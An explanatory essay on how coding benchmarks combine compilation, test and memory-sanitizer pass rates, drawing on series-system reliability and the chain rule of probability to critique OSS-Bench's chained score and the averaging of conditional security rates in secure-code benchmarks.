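# Chained pass rates in coding benchmarks: what the product of compilation, test and sanitizer scores measures

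## Series systems and the three checks on generated code

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks for measuring how well a large language model writes software. The simplest benchmarks report the share of generated programs that pass some tests. Others put the code through several checks in a row and multiply the results, giving each model a single score for whether its code compiles, works and handles memory safely. *OSS-Bench* (Jiang, Yap and Liang, 2025) builds such a score from compilation, a test suite and a tool that detects memory errors.

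Reliability engineers multiply success rates to predict whether a machine with many parts will work, and they did so long before language models existed. The conditions under which this calculation gives the right answer are well understood, and most of that knowledge applies to code. However, the parts of a machine usually run at the same time, whereas checks on code run one after another, and a program that fails an early check is not counted in the later ones.

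### The product law

A series system is a system that works only if every one of its parts works. ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, an online reference text for engineers, uses a personal computer as its example. The computer has a motherboard, a hard drive, a power supply and a processor, and if any of them fails, the computer fails. Engineers draw this as a block diagram, with one box for each part and all the boxes on a single line:

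`start → [motherboard] → [hard drive] → [power supply] → [processor] → end`

The system works if there is a path from start to end that runs only through working boxes. A series system has only one path, so one broken box blocks it. A spare part would appear as a second branch around the part it backs up. The diagram shows only which failures bring the system down, not how the parts are wired.

The reliability of a part is the probability that it works for some stated time, say 100 hours. If the parts have reliabilities r1, r2 and so on up to rn, the reliability R of the whole series system is

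R = r1 × r2 × ... × rn

Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 therefore make a system with a reliability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Reliability can fall much further in a long chain. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) gives an example of a system with 400 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99. The system's reliability is only 0.018, so about 982 out of 1,000 such systems will fail within the stated time. The same law can be used to set targets for the parts from a target for the whole system. A communication system made of a transmitter, a receiver and a coder can reach 0.729 overall if each of the three reaches 0.90.

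The weakest part of a series system has the most influence on its reliability. In ReliaWiki's example, three parts have reliabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.504. Improving the weakest part by ten percentage points raises the system's reliability to 0.576, while the same improvement to the strongest part raises it only to 0.560. An engineer with a limited budget should normally improve the weakest part first.

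This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, meaning that knowing whether one part has failed does not change the probability that another has. A power supply that sends a voltage spike into the motherboard as it dies breaks this assumption, because the two failures then tend to occur together. When parts depend on each other, the true reliability of the system can be higher or lower than the plain product. The Department of Defense considers independence a fair assumption for most practical purposes and adds that engineers must otherwise use conditional probabilities, which are probabilities calculated given that something else has already happened. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* instead proposes adjusting the figures for each unit to reflect the stresses that the other units put on it, and then multiplying as before. Both methods replace a part's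 reliability on its own with a reliability that accounts for the other parts.

The product law came out of the German missile programme of the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down early in the English Channel, even though the builders had taken care to use good parts. Robert Lusser, whom they describe as a mathematician called in to analyse the missile, derived the product law, which explained how a large number of good parts can still make a poor system. The Department of Defense gives part of the credit to Erich Pieruschka, who observed the special case in which all the parts are equally reliable. If one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers sometimes call the general formula Lusser's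 law, but more often they call it the formula for the reliability of a series system.

### What each check detects

Treating generated code as a series system means counting a program as good only if it passes every check, also called a stage or gate. The three checks considered here detect quite different faults.

The first check is whether the code compiles. In languages such as C, C++ and Rust, a compiler must translate the program's text into machine instructions before a computer can run it. The compiler stops with an error if the text breaks the grammar of the language (an invalid keyword, for instance) or refers to something that does not exist, such as an undefined variable. Successful compilation is weak evidence of quality, because a function that should sort a list but empties it instead may still compile.

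The second check is a test suite, a collection of tests that developers have written for the software. A typical test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Some tests exercise a single function and others the whole program, and many were added after a bug got through, to detect it if it comes back. Jiang and colleagues treat testing as a proxy for correctness, which seems right because code that passes its tests may still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. In what follows, functional code means code that passes the functional tests it was given.

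The third check looks for memory errors. C and C++ do little to stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't access. Writing past the end of a reserved block is a buffer overflow, and using a block after the program has given it back is a use-after-free error. Attackers can exploit both, sometimes to take control of the program. A sanitizer is a tool built into a compiled program that reports such errors, or other kinds of undefined behaviour (operations whose result the language leaves open), while the program runs. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, which is widely used, combines extra instructions inserted by the compiler with a run-time library. It detects accesses outside the bounds of a block, use-after-free errors and attempts to free the same block twice, among other things. Programs built with it typically run at about half their normal speed.

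Suppose a model writes a C function that should add up the ten numbers in a list, but the loop runs one step too far and reads an eleventh. The code is grammatical, so it compiles. If the memory just after the list happens to hold a zero, the sum is still correct and the test passes. When the same test runs with AddressSanitizer on, the function fails the sanitizer check because the eleventh read is outside the list.

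Compilation has to come first because the tests and the sanitizer both need a program to run. The order of the other two checks is more of a choice, since a sanitizer can also detect memory errors in programs that run but give wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues say they assess memory safety only for functional code. This convention is reasonable because developers are unlikely to keep code that fails its tests, and memory errors in discarded code do no harm.

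### Rates over all programs and rates over survivors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 compile. Of those that compile, 600 pass the tests, and 500 of those 600 also run without a sanitizer alert. These counts give two different sets of rates, depending on the denominator.

| Stage | Programs that enter | Programs that pass | Passes ÷ programs that enter (conditional rate) | Passes ÷ all 1,000 programs (unconditional rate) |
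|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test suite | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Sanitizer | 600 | 500 | 0.833 | 0.50 |

A conditional rate is the share of programs that pass a stage among those that passed all the earlier stages. An unconditional rate is the share of all generated programs that have some property. The joint rate, which is presumably what a reader of the benchmark wants, is the share of all generated programs that pass every stage. Here it is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.50.

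The product of the conditional rates is the joint rate, 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.833 = 0.50. Multiplying the unconditional rates instead gives 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.24, which would mean 240 good programs when there are 500.

The error is easy to trace. The unconditional rate for the test suite, 0.60, is already low because 200 programs never compiled. It equals 0.80 × 0.75. The unconditional rate for the sanitizer, 0.50, likewise contains the losses at all three stages. Multiplying the three figures therefore brings in the compilation rate three times and the test rate twice:

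0.80 × (0.80 × 0.75) × (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.833) = 0.24

A program that fails to compile lowers the score three times, because it also counts as a failure on the tests and the sanitizer check, even though neither was run on it.

The distortion is not limited to weak models. If 90 percent of the programs that reach each of the three checks pass it, the joint rate is 0.729, as it was for the transmitter, receiver and coder. The unconditional rates are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, and their product is about 0.53. That product makes nearly half of the output look defective, when the true share is a little over a quarter.

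The distortion also differs between models, which is perhaps the more serious problem for a benchmark meant to compare them. Suppose two models each produce 500 good programs out of 1,000. Half of the first model's programs fail to compile, and the rest pass every check. Its unconditional rates are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, and their product is 0.125. All of the second model's programs compile and pass the tests, but half trigger a sanitizer alert. Its rates are 1, 1 and 0.50, and their product is 0.50. Both models produce the same number of programs that pass all three checks, but the second scores four times as high because its failures come at the last check.

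(The example contains a simplification. It counts a program that never reached the sanitizer as one that did not run cleanly. A tester who ran the sanitizer on the 200 programs that compiled and failed their tests might find that 140 of them were clean, and the unconditional rate for memory safety would then be 640 out of 1,000, or 0.64. The product of the unconditional rates would be 0.31, still well short of 0.50.)

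### The chain rule

That the conditional rates multiply to exactly 0.50 is no accident of the numbers. Write C for the event that a program compiles, F for the event that it passes the functional tests, and S for the event that it runs without a sanitizer alert. The chain rule of probability is

P(C and F and S) = P(C) × P(F given C) × P(S given C and F)

The left side is the joint rate and the right side is the product of the conditional rates. The rule follows from what a conditional probability is. P(F given C) means P(C and F) divided by P(C), so multiplying it by P(C) simply gives back P(C and F), and the last factor works in the same way. With counts instead of probabilities the cancelling is plain to see:

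800/1,000 × 600/800 × 500/600 = 500/1,000

The product is correct however strongly the stages depend on each other, provided that the programs that pass one stage are the same ones that enter the next. ReliaWiki starts with the chain rule as the general formula for a series system, then gives Lusser's product as the special case in which the parts are independent. In that case, the conditional rate P(F given C) equals the unconditional rate P(F).

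A generated program that does not compile cannot pass any tests, so passing the tests depends statistically on compiling unless every program compiles or none passes the tests. In the example, P(F) is 0.60 across all programs, and P(F given C) is 0.75 among those that compile. An engineer who applied the plain product law to the unconditional rates would wrongly assume that compiling and passing the tests are independent.

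The Department of Defense remarks that conditional probabilities only make the calculations more complex. That is reasonable for hardware, because an engineer who has tested each part on a bench knows its reliability alone, and would need further experiments to learn how it behaves in a machine where the other parts are working. In a sequence of checks, the conditional rate is easier to measure. Only code that passes one check goes on to the next, so the tester gets the conditional rate by counting passes at each stage.

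A conditional rate, however, depends on the order of the checks. Suppose the tester in the example swaps the last two gates, so that the sanitizer runs on all 800 compiled programs and finds the same 640 clean. These still include the 500 programs that pass all three checks. The conditional rates are now 0.80 for compilation, 0.80 for the sanitizer and about 0.78 for the tests, and their product, the joint rate, is still 0.50. But the memory-safety rate has fallen from 0.833 to 0.80, because it now covers all compiled programs instead of only those that passed the tests. Two benchmarks that order the checks differently could therefore publish different but correct memory-safety rates for the same programs.

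Multiplying the scores is therefore valid when they are conditional rates over the same programs. Published scores are not always labelled as conditional, however. A score of 0.60 for "tests" could be a share of all programs or only of those that passed the earlier checks.

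## How OSS-Bench builds its chained score

OSS-Bench gives each model raw scores from 0 to 100 for compilation, tests and memory safety, then multiplies the three. The formula looks like the chain rule of probability, but whether it works like it depends on what each score counts, and therefore on how the benchmark runs its checks on the code.

### Editing, compiling and testing

Jiang and colleagues take functions from existing open-source software and ask a model to improve them, which is a common way of using a coding assistant. They looked for large projects in compiled languages with thorough test suites and chose the PHP interpreter and the SQLite database engine. A parsing tool extracts the functions, and a filter removes the very short and very long ones, about a tenth of the total. This leaves 10,534 functions from PHP and 7,321 from SQLite.

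The model receives one function at a time. In the prompt printed on the benchmark's leaderboard page, Jiang and colleagues ask for an optimised version that is memory-safe and more efficient, with no explanation. In their sample response, the model adds a null-pointer check to a short PHP function that fetches the current item in a sequence, and removes a temporary variable. The researchers mention memory safety because the benchmark later scores it, and they ask for efficiency to discourage trivial edits.

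A model loses points when its edits break something that worked in the original code, but none of the three checks measures efficiency or any other improvement. The unedited PHP code would therefore score 99.6, missing 100 only because a few of its tests fail.

For the compilation score, the benchmark replaces one function at a time with the model's version, rebuilds the whole project and records whether the build succeeds. It excludes edits that have no effect on the build. The raw compilation score s1 is the percentage of the remaining functions that compile. Several strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added error handling to a function in PHP's main file and passed it one argument too many, so the compiler rejected the code. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models were copying a pattern common elsewhere in PHP.

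For the test score, OSS-Bench draws a random bundle of functions that compiled, about 100 for PHP and 73 for SQLite, and swaps them all in together rather than testing each edit alone. It then runs the project's test suite. It repeats this 1,000 times with a new bundle each time. The raw test score s2 is the average percentage of tests that pass.

The benchmark keeps the sanitizers on throughout, collects their alerts from the compilation and test logs, and removes duplicates. The raw memory-safety score s3 starts at 100 and loses 0.69 points for each unique alert on PHP, or 0.19 on SQLite, with a minimum of zero. An alert for a memory leak, which is memory that a program reserves and never releases, lowers the score by half as much as other alerts.

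### The formula and the case for chaining

The chained scores c1, c2 and c3 follow from the raw scores:

c1 = s1

c2 = s2 × c1/100

c3 = s3 × c2/100

The final score is the average of the three chained scores plus a bonus for making changes:

score = (c1 + c2 + c3)/3 + 0.1 × d

Here d is the average number of lines per function that differ from the original. The bonus exists because a model could avoid all damage by returning every function unchanged. The benchmark also excludes models whose edits fall below a minimum size. The three chained scores have equal weights by default, but users can change the weights with sliders on the leaderboard page.

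Unlike adding up the raw scores, multiplying them gives broken code no credit for being safe. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that benchmarks must judge function and security together, because a program that does nothing has no security weaknesses. They compare 32 models by running a functional test and a security test on each generated program, and they report the joint rate, which is the share of programs that pass both.

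The same problem arises in OSS-Bench, because a function that does not compile is never tested and so cannot trigger an alert during the tests. On PHP, Meta's Llama 3.3 has a raw memory-safety score of 47.6, compared with 38.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. But only 71 percent of Llama's edits compile, against 84 percent of Qwen's, and Llama also does worse on the tests. Llama's memory-safety score is probably higher partly because less of its code runs. Chaining reverses the order, with a c3 of 22.0 for Qwen and 21.0 for Llama. That seems the better ranking, but it does not show that multiplication corrects by the right amount.

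### Whether the factors are conditional rates

For c3 to be a joint rate, all three raw scores would have to be conditional rates over the same functions. Only s1 meets this requirement, because it is a share of functions and compilation has no earlier stage to condition on.

The test score starts from the right group, since only functions that compiled can enter a bundle. But it is a share of tests, not of functions, and the two shares can be far apart. Suppose that 99 of the 100 functions in a bundle are fine and the other breaks the formatting of dates. Perhaps 2 percent of PHP's tests fail, and the bundle scores 98. If the one bad edit breaks the copying of text instead, half of the tests might fail and the bundle would score 50. The share of good functions is 99 percent in both cases. So s2 depends on how much of the software relies on the broken functions, as well as on how many of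 them there are. (It also depends on the size of the bundle, because a bundle behaves much like a series system.)

Because OSS-Bench tests functions in bundles, it also has no test result for any single function. For a strong model, each PHP function that compiles appears in roughly ten of the 1,000 bundles, always with about 99 others. When tests fail, the procedure does not identify which edit was responsible. It therefore produces no list of functions that passed the tests, so the memory-safety check cannot be limited to those functions.

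Jiang and colleagues also do not say how s2 accounts for runs in which a bundle damages the software so badly that the test suite cannot start. They mark such runs "N/A", in deep red, in a plot of the results. How the average treats these runs could matter a good deal for weak models. If 100 of the 1,000 runs fail to start and the other 900 average 80 percent, s2 is 80 when the average leaves out the failed runs and 72 when it counts them as zeros.

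The memory-safety score, s3, is even less like a conditional rate. It is the number of points left after deductions, and it is not divided by the number of functions tested. Doubling the test runs would make the estimates of s2 more precise, but it could only add to the list of unique alerts, so s3 would stay the same or fall. A larger project would also tend to produce more alerts, even if each edit were just as safe. The smaller penalty for SQLite may be an attempt to allow for differences between projects, since the models trigger far more alerts there. With leaks counted as half, GPT-o3-mini's scores imply between 22 and 23 alerts on PHP and nearly 150 on SQLite.

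Jiang and colleagues justify the chaining by saying that they assess memory safety only for code that works, but the procedure they describe collects alerts from every test run, whether or not the tests pass. AddressSanitizer's default behavior makes this mismatch worse. According to Clang's documentation, it stops the program at the first error it detects and returns an error code, so a test that triggers a memory error will usually fail as well. Many of the alerts must therefore come from failed tests.

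This also means that one fault can lower the score twice. When the function that should add up ten numbers reads an eleventh, AddressSanitizer stops the program, so the test fails and s2 falls, and the alert then lowers s3. (Stopping early can also work in a model's favour, because any further errors that the same test would have reached stay hidden unless another test finds them.)

The three factors are a share of functions, a share of tests and a balance of points, so their product is not the probability of any event. Claude's c3 of 70.1 on PHP, for example, does not mean that 70 percent of its edits compile, work and are safe.

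A rough calculation shows how much the choice of units matters. Claude's s3 of 84.13 implies about 23 alerts, and at most about 9,800 of its functions compiled. If 9,800 functions took part in the test runs and each alert came from a different function, about 99.8 percent of them would be clean. Using this figure instead of s3 would raise c3 from 70.1 to 83.1. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on PHP, has a published s3 of 0.01, but about 97 percent of its functions would be clean if it triggered 145 alerts. A true rate would barely separate the models, which is perhaps why Jiang and colleagues preferred a penalty. The penalty does separate them, by an amount that depends on its size.

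### The PHP scores reworked

The 17 models in the comparison date from early 2025 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues last revised their paper on 20 May 2025, when the newest of these models were only a few weeks old. Santos de Moura and colleagues date Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 to April of that year and list 2026 successors for both. The scores are useful for seeing how the formula behaves, but not for choosing a model now.

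The table below gives the published raw scores for PHP, with the chained scores and their average worked out from them.

| Model | s1 = c1 | s2 | s3 | c2 | c3 | Average of c1, c2, c3 | Bonus | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.97 | 89.61 | 84.13 | 83.3 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 3.18 | 85.3 |
| GPT-o1 | 93.45 | 86.81 | 89.65 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 82.4 | 2.52 | 85.0 |
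| GPT-o3-mini | 92.72 | 89.80 | 84.48 | 83.3 | 70.3 | 82.1 | 2.43 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-A3B 30B | 92.90 | 82.71 | 68.95 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 74.2 | 1.11 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.27 | 76.12 | 59.29 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 1.66 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.36 | 74.93 | 55.84 | 66.2 | 37.0 | 63.8 | 1.52 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84.47 | 72.77 | 53.77 | 61.5 | 33.1 | 59.7 | 3.16 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 83.50 | 68.79 | 38.25 | 57.4 | 22.0 | 54.3 | 2.50 | 56.8 |
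| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.08 | 64.41 | 34.11 | 50.9 | 17.4 | 49.1 | 2.10 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.89 | 62.17 | 47.56 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 45.3 | 3.40 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.32 | 63.28 | 30.66 | 45.1 | 13.8 | 43.4 | 1.96 | 45.4 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 73.35 | 56.81 | 12.37 | 41.7 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 2.54 | 42.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.59 | 58.53 | 25.14 | 39.0 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 3.12 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 67.06 | 44.17 | 23.76 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 34.6 | 2.09 | 36.7 |
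| CodeGemma 7B | 65.48 | 41.76 | 12.37 | 27.3 | 3.4 | 32.1 | 1.55 | 33.6 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 53.52 | 34.53 | 18.93 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 25.2 | 2.67 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.26 | 28.26 | 0.01 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.87 | 20.5 |

All 17 published scores come out right, apart from small differences due to rounding in the displayed averages. For Claude the steps are

c2 = 89.61 × 0.9297 = 83.3

c3 = 84.13 × 0.833 = 70.1

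(92.97 + 83.3 + 70.1)/3 = 82.1

and adding the bonus of 3.18 gives 85.3.

Dividing the points a model lost on memory safety by 0.69 gives its number of alerts, with each leak counted as half an alert. Claude lost 15.87 points, equivalent to 23 alerts, and GPT-o1 lost 10.35, equivalent to 15. The actual counts are higher if some of the alerts were leaks. The division gives a whole number or a half, as expected, for every model except Mistral 7B, which scored 0.01. That appears to be the lowest score the software assigns. If so, Mistral had at least 145 alerts, and further alerts would not have lowered its score.

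The penalty of 0.69 per alert strongly affects which model ranks first. Before the bonus, GPT-o1 leads Claude by 82.4 to 82.1. With a penalty of 0.1, Claude's s3 would be 97.7 and GPT-o1's 98.5, and Claude would lead on average by 85.9 to 84.8, even without the bonus. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.56, so applying SQLite's penalty of 0.19 to PHP would also put Claude ahead. Jiang and colleagues say that users can configure the penalty, but nothing in the data makes 0.69 more correct than 0.5, which would reverse the order of the top two models.

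Claude still comes first in the published ranking, by 85.3 to 85.0, because of the bonus. It gets 3.18 points for its edits and GPT-o1 gets 2.52, a difference of 0.66 that outweighs Claude's 0.3-point deficit before the bonus. The bonus rises with the number of lines changed, whether or not the changes improve the code. In one of the paper's examples, most models added unnecessary statements to a simple PHP function for handling a text encoding and broke the build. Only Qwen3-A3B's version compiled. Jiang and colleagues praise the model for recognising that no change was needed, yet it has the smallest bonus in the table.

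The size of the bonus is also uncertain. The formula adds a tenth of the number of changed lines, but only adding the full figure in the paper's "Delta (10%)" column reproduces the published scores. The most likely explanation is that the column already contains the tenth. Claude would then have changed about 32 lines per function, which seems like a lot for such short functions, although a comparison tool may count a rewritten line twice, as removed and as added. If the column instead gives the number of changed lines, the bonus has ten times its stated weight, and cutting it to a tenth would put GPT-o1 first, by 82.7 to 82.4.

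A gap of 0.3 points is too small to rank two models. Jiang and colleagues report no error bars because, they explain, their results are deterministic. They fixed the random seed for most models, so a repeat run should give the same output, but they could not do this for the Claude models. A fixed seed also makes only one set of responses repeatable and doesn't show how much the score would change with another set. If alerts behave like other rare, independent events, a count of 23 will typically vary by about 5 either way. On PHP, a difference of five alerts would change Claude's final score by almost one point, which is three times its lead.

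### What the average measures

Averaging the chained scores is a separate decision from multiplying the raw ones, and it changes what the final number means. If the factors were true conditional rates, c1 would be the share of programs that compile, c2 the share that compile and pass the tests, and c3 the share that also pass the sanitizer checks. Their average would be the expected share of stages that a program passes before its first failure.

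The 1,000 programs of the earlier example show why. Of these, 800 compiled, 600 also passed the tests and 500 passed all three checks. So 200 programs passed no stage, 200 passed one, 100 passed two and 500 passed three. That makes 200 + 200 + 1,500 = 1,900 stages passed out of a possible 3,000, or 0.633. Counting by stage instead of by program gives the same total, 800 + 600 + 500, and hence the same result:

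(0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.633

This is a reasonable measure of how far code gets through the checks. It may be useful to a developer willing to repair code, if code that compiles but fails its tests is easier to repair than code that doesn't compile. But it is higher than the joint rate of 0.50 whenever some programs compile but fail a later check, because it gives a third of the credit for compiling and another third for passing the tests. A model whose code always compiled but never passed a test would score 33.

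StarCoder2's result on SQLite is an extreme case. Its raw scores are 81.61, 41.33 and 0.01, so its chained scores are 81.6, 33.7 and practically zero. Their average is 38.4, of which compilation contributes 27.2, and the bonus raises the published score to 40.4. The chained score for all three checks is practically zero, so reading the published score as the share of edits that pass every check would be badly misleading.

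The average can also reverse the order of two models by c3. On PHP, Microsoft's Phi-4 has a c3 nearly twice as high as StarCoder2's, but StarCoder2 finishes ahead, by 42.6 to 41.6, because more of its edits compile. At the top of the table, moving the sliders to put all the weight on c3 would place GPT-o1 ahead of Claude, by 75.2 to 73.3 with the bonus included.

Compilation has the most influence on the average because s1 is a factor in all three chained scores, while s3 is a factor in only one. For Claude, one extra point on s1 would raise the average by 0.88 points, compared with 0.57 for s2 and 0.28 for s3. Taken alone, c3 behaves like a series system, in which the weakest part has the most influence. Claude's lowest raw score is s3, for memory safety, so an extra point there would raise c3 more than an extra point on either of the other checks, even though it would raise the average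 the least.

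## When multiplying conditional pass rates is exact, and how averaging breaks it

OSS-Bench tests functions in bundles, but several benchmarks of secure code test each generated program on its own, for both function and security. Their figures can give an exact joint rate, but only if the reader multiplies the right ones. Averaging rates over tasks before multiplying them is a mistake that is easy to miss, and it can give 25 percent whether the true joint rate is 45 percent or 5 percent.

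### What an exact product requires

The counts in a product of conditional rates cancel only under these conditions:

- Every stage counts the same unit, such as a program (in OSS-Bench the units differ).
- Every stage uses the same generated programs.
- The denominator at each stage contains all the survivors of the earlier stages and nothing else.
- A program either passes a stage or fails it, with no partial credit.
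- The tester adds up the counts over all tasks before dividing.

Researchers trying to make models write safer code have often broken the rule about using the same programs. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier work measured function on one set of tasks and security on another. This was because the prompts used to provoke insecure code came without functional tests, while the standard functional benchmarks gave models little opportunity to write a vulnerability (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*).

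Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of general programming puzzles and writes secure code for 90 percent of a set of database tasks. The product is 72 percent, but this isn't the pass rate of any group of programs, because no program was tested for both. If only half of the model's database programs work, at most 50 percent of them can be both working and secure.

The product also stops being exact when a stage's count omits programs that passed the previous stage. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 600 reached the sanitizer and 500 ran cleanly. Suppose 60 of the other 100 timed out and the tester dropped them from the count. The conditional rate would rise from 500/600 (0.833) to 500/540 (0.926), and the product from 0.50 to 0.56, although still only 500 programs ran cleanly.

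This kind of exclusion happens in practice. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, note that before calculating their results, the developers of SafeCoder, a training method for safer code, removed programs that could not be parsed or compiled. They also found that a rival method, which forces certain security-related keywords into the code, returns no code when the keywords are missing. A tester who ignored these blank responses would get a rate that covers only the requests the method answered. One remedy is to count them as failures. In its tests of commercial models, *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) counts refusals and invalid output as unsafe.

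### Several attempts at one task

Most code benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the functional tests for a task. The tester generates n programs, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The estimate for the task is

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark then averages the result over its tasks. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass.

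*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a task half of the time, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and the tester generates two programs. Both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half of the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, so its expected value is 0.625. The formula with choose gives 0, 1 and 1, so its expected value is 0.75, which matches the true pass@2.

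The joint measure uses the same formula but replaces c with sp, the number of programs that are both functional and secure. For k = 1, it equals the joint rate. Fu and colleagues call the measure secure-pass@k, and others call it func-sec@k, a name associated with *CWEval* (2025). Each task in that benchmark has separate functional and security tests and two reference solutions, a secure one that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports func-sec@k as its main result, alongside the separate functional and security rates, to show whether a gain in security came with a loss of functionality.

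When k is greater than 1, the separate measures can be completely misleading. Suppose a task has two generated programs, one that passes the functional tests but is insecure and another that is secure but fails the functional tests. At least one program is functional, so pass@2 is 100 percent, and at least one is secure, so the matching security measure, secure@2, is also 100 percent. Their product is 100 percent, yet secure-pass@2 is zero because neither program is both functional and secure. Pass@2 and secure@2 each score the pair rather than a single program, so a different program can satisfy each measure.

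The risk analysis study found real cases of this sort when it generated ten programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks. Given only the task, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote at least one secure program for 50.4 percent of the tasks (60), but at least one that was both functional and secure for only 43.7 percent (52). For the other eight of those 60 tasks, none of its secure programs worked.

Conditional rates do not solve the problem for larger k. Fu and colleagues define a conditional measure, secure@k-pass, as the probability that at least one of k functional programs is also secure:

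secure@k-pass = 1 − choose(c − sp, k) / choose(c, k)

Suppose five of ten programs are functional and one of these five is secure. For k = 1 the product is exact, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the share of programs that are both functional and secure. For k = 2, pass@2 is 0.78 and secure@2-pass is 0.40, which multiply to 0.31, but the true secure-pass@2 is only 0.20. The product is too high because secure@2-pass is computed over pairs in which both programs are functional, while a pair can pass pass@2 with only one functional program.

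The joint figure for several attempts should therefore be calculated directly from sp. Wendlinger and colleagues doubt that a success among ten attempts is much use to a developer who wants code immediately and can't tell which attempt is good.

### Averages of conditional rates

With one attempt, the product of the conditional pass rates is exact within each task, but benchmarks publish averages over many tasks. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, A and B.

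| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 9 functional, all 9 secure | 9 functional, none secure |
| Task B | 1 functional, insecure | 1 functional, secure |
| Functional rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Conditional rate, averaged over tasks | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 |
| Product of the two rates | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True joint rate | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The published rates and their product are the same in both cases, although the model in case 1 produces nine times as many good programs. Averaging over tasks gives the single functional program in task B as much weight as the nine in task A combined. Pooling the counts first gives each functional program equal weight, so the conditional rate is 9/10 in case 1 and 1/10 in case 2. Multiplying these by 0.50 gives the correct 0.45 and 0.05.

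The size of the error has a simple formula. Write p for the functional rate on a task and s for the share of its functional programs that are secure. If every task has the same number of programs, the joint rate is the average of p × s, and

average of (p × s) = (average of p) × (average of s) + covariance of p and s

The covariance measures whether tasks with a high p also tend to have a high s. It is calculated by subtracting the average p and the average s from each task's values, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the results over all tasks. In case 1, task A is 0.4 above the average on p and 0.5 above it on s, while task B is equally far below on both. The covariance is therefore 0.20, which is the gap between the product of the averages, 0.25, and the average of the products, 0.45. In case 2 it is −0.20. Multiplying the averages is exact only when the covariance is zero,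 for instance because p or s is the same on every task.

A task with no functional programs has no conditional rate, because calculating one would mean dividing zero by zero. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) assigns such tasks a zero in its version of the conditional measure, Secure@Pass1. The same rule appears for secure@k-pass in *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and in work by Wang and colleagues. This avoids an undefined result, but it also counts functional failures in a rate that should exclude them.

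A model that gives nearly the same answer every time it attempts a task might write functional programs for eight of ten tasks, with six of those eight also secure. The functional rate is 0.80, the joint rate is 0.60, and the correct conditional rate is 6/8 = 0.75. Scoring the two failed tasks as zero lowers the average conditional rate to 6/10 = 0.60 and the product to 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, which counts the functional failures twice. Leaving those two tasks out of the average would restore 0.75 and give the right product here, but it would not correct the example with tasks A and B, because both of those tasks have a functional program.

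Gadey and colleagues' results show the effect. They tested five models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, generating five programs per task. Unit tests check function, and CodeQL searches the source code for known weaknesses without running it. Without any help on security, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B has a functional rate of 85.1 percent, a Secure@Pass1 of 61.7 percent and a joint rate of 61.3 percent. The last two are almost equal, as one would expect if the five answers to a task mostly succeed or fail together. Multiplying the first two gives 52.5 percent, nearly nine points below the joint rate.

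Five models, each with and without the researchers' method, make ten sets of results, and in nine of them the product is between two and nine points below the joint rate. (The remaining set has a Secure@Pass1 slightly below its joint rate, which the definition makes impossible, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

The gap is much wider when few programs are functional. Wendlinger and colleagues tested StarCoder2 7B with a comment at the start of the code that emphasised security. Only 19.6 percent of its programs were functional, and 13.7 percent were both functional and secure, so about 70 percent of the functional programs were secure. The published conditional rate, which is an average over tasks, is only 32.3 percent. It is probably lower because tasks without a functional program count as zero. Multiplying it by the functional rate gives 6.3 percent, less than half of the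 true joint rate.

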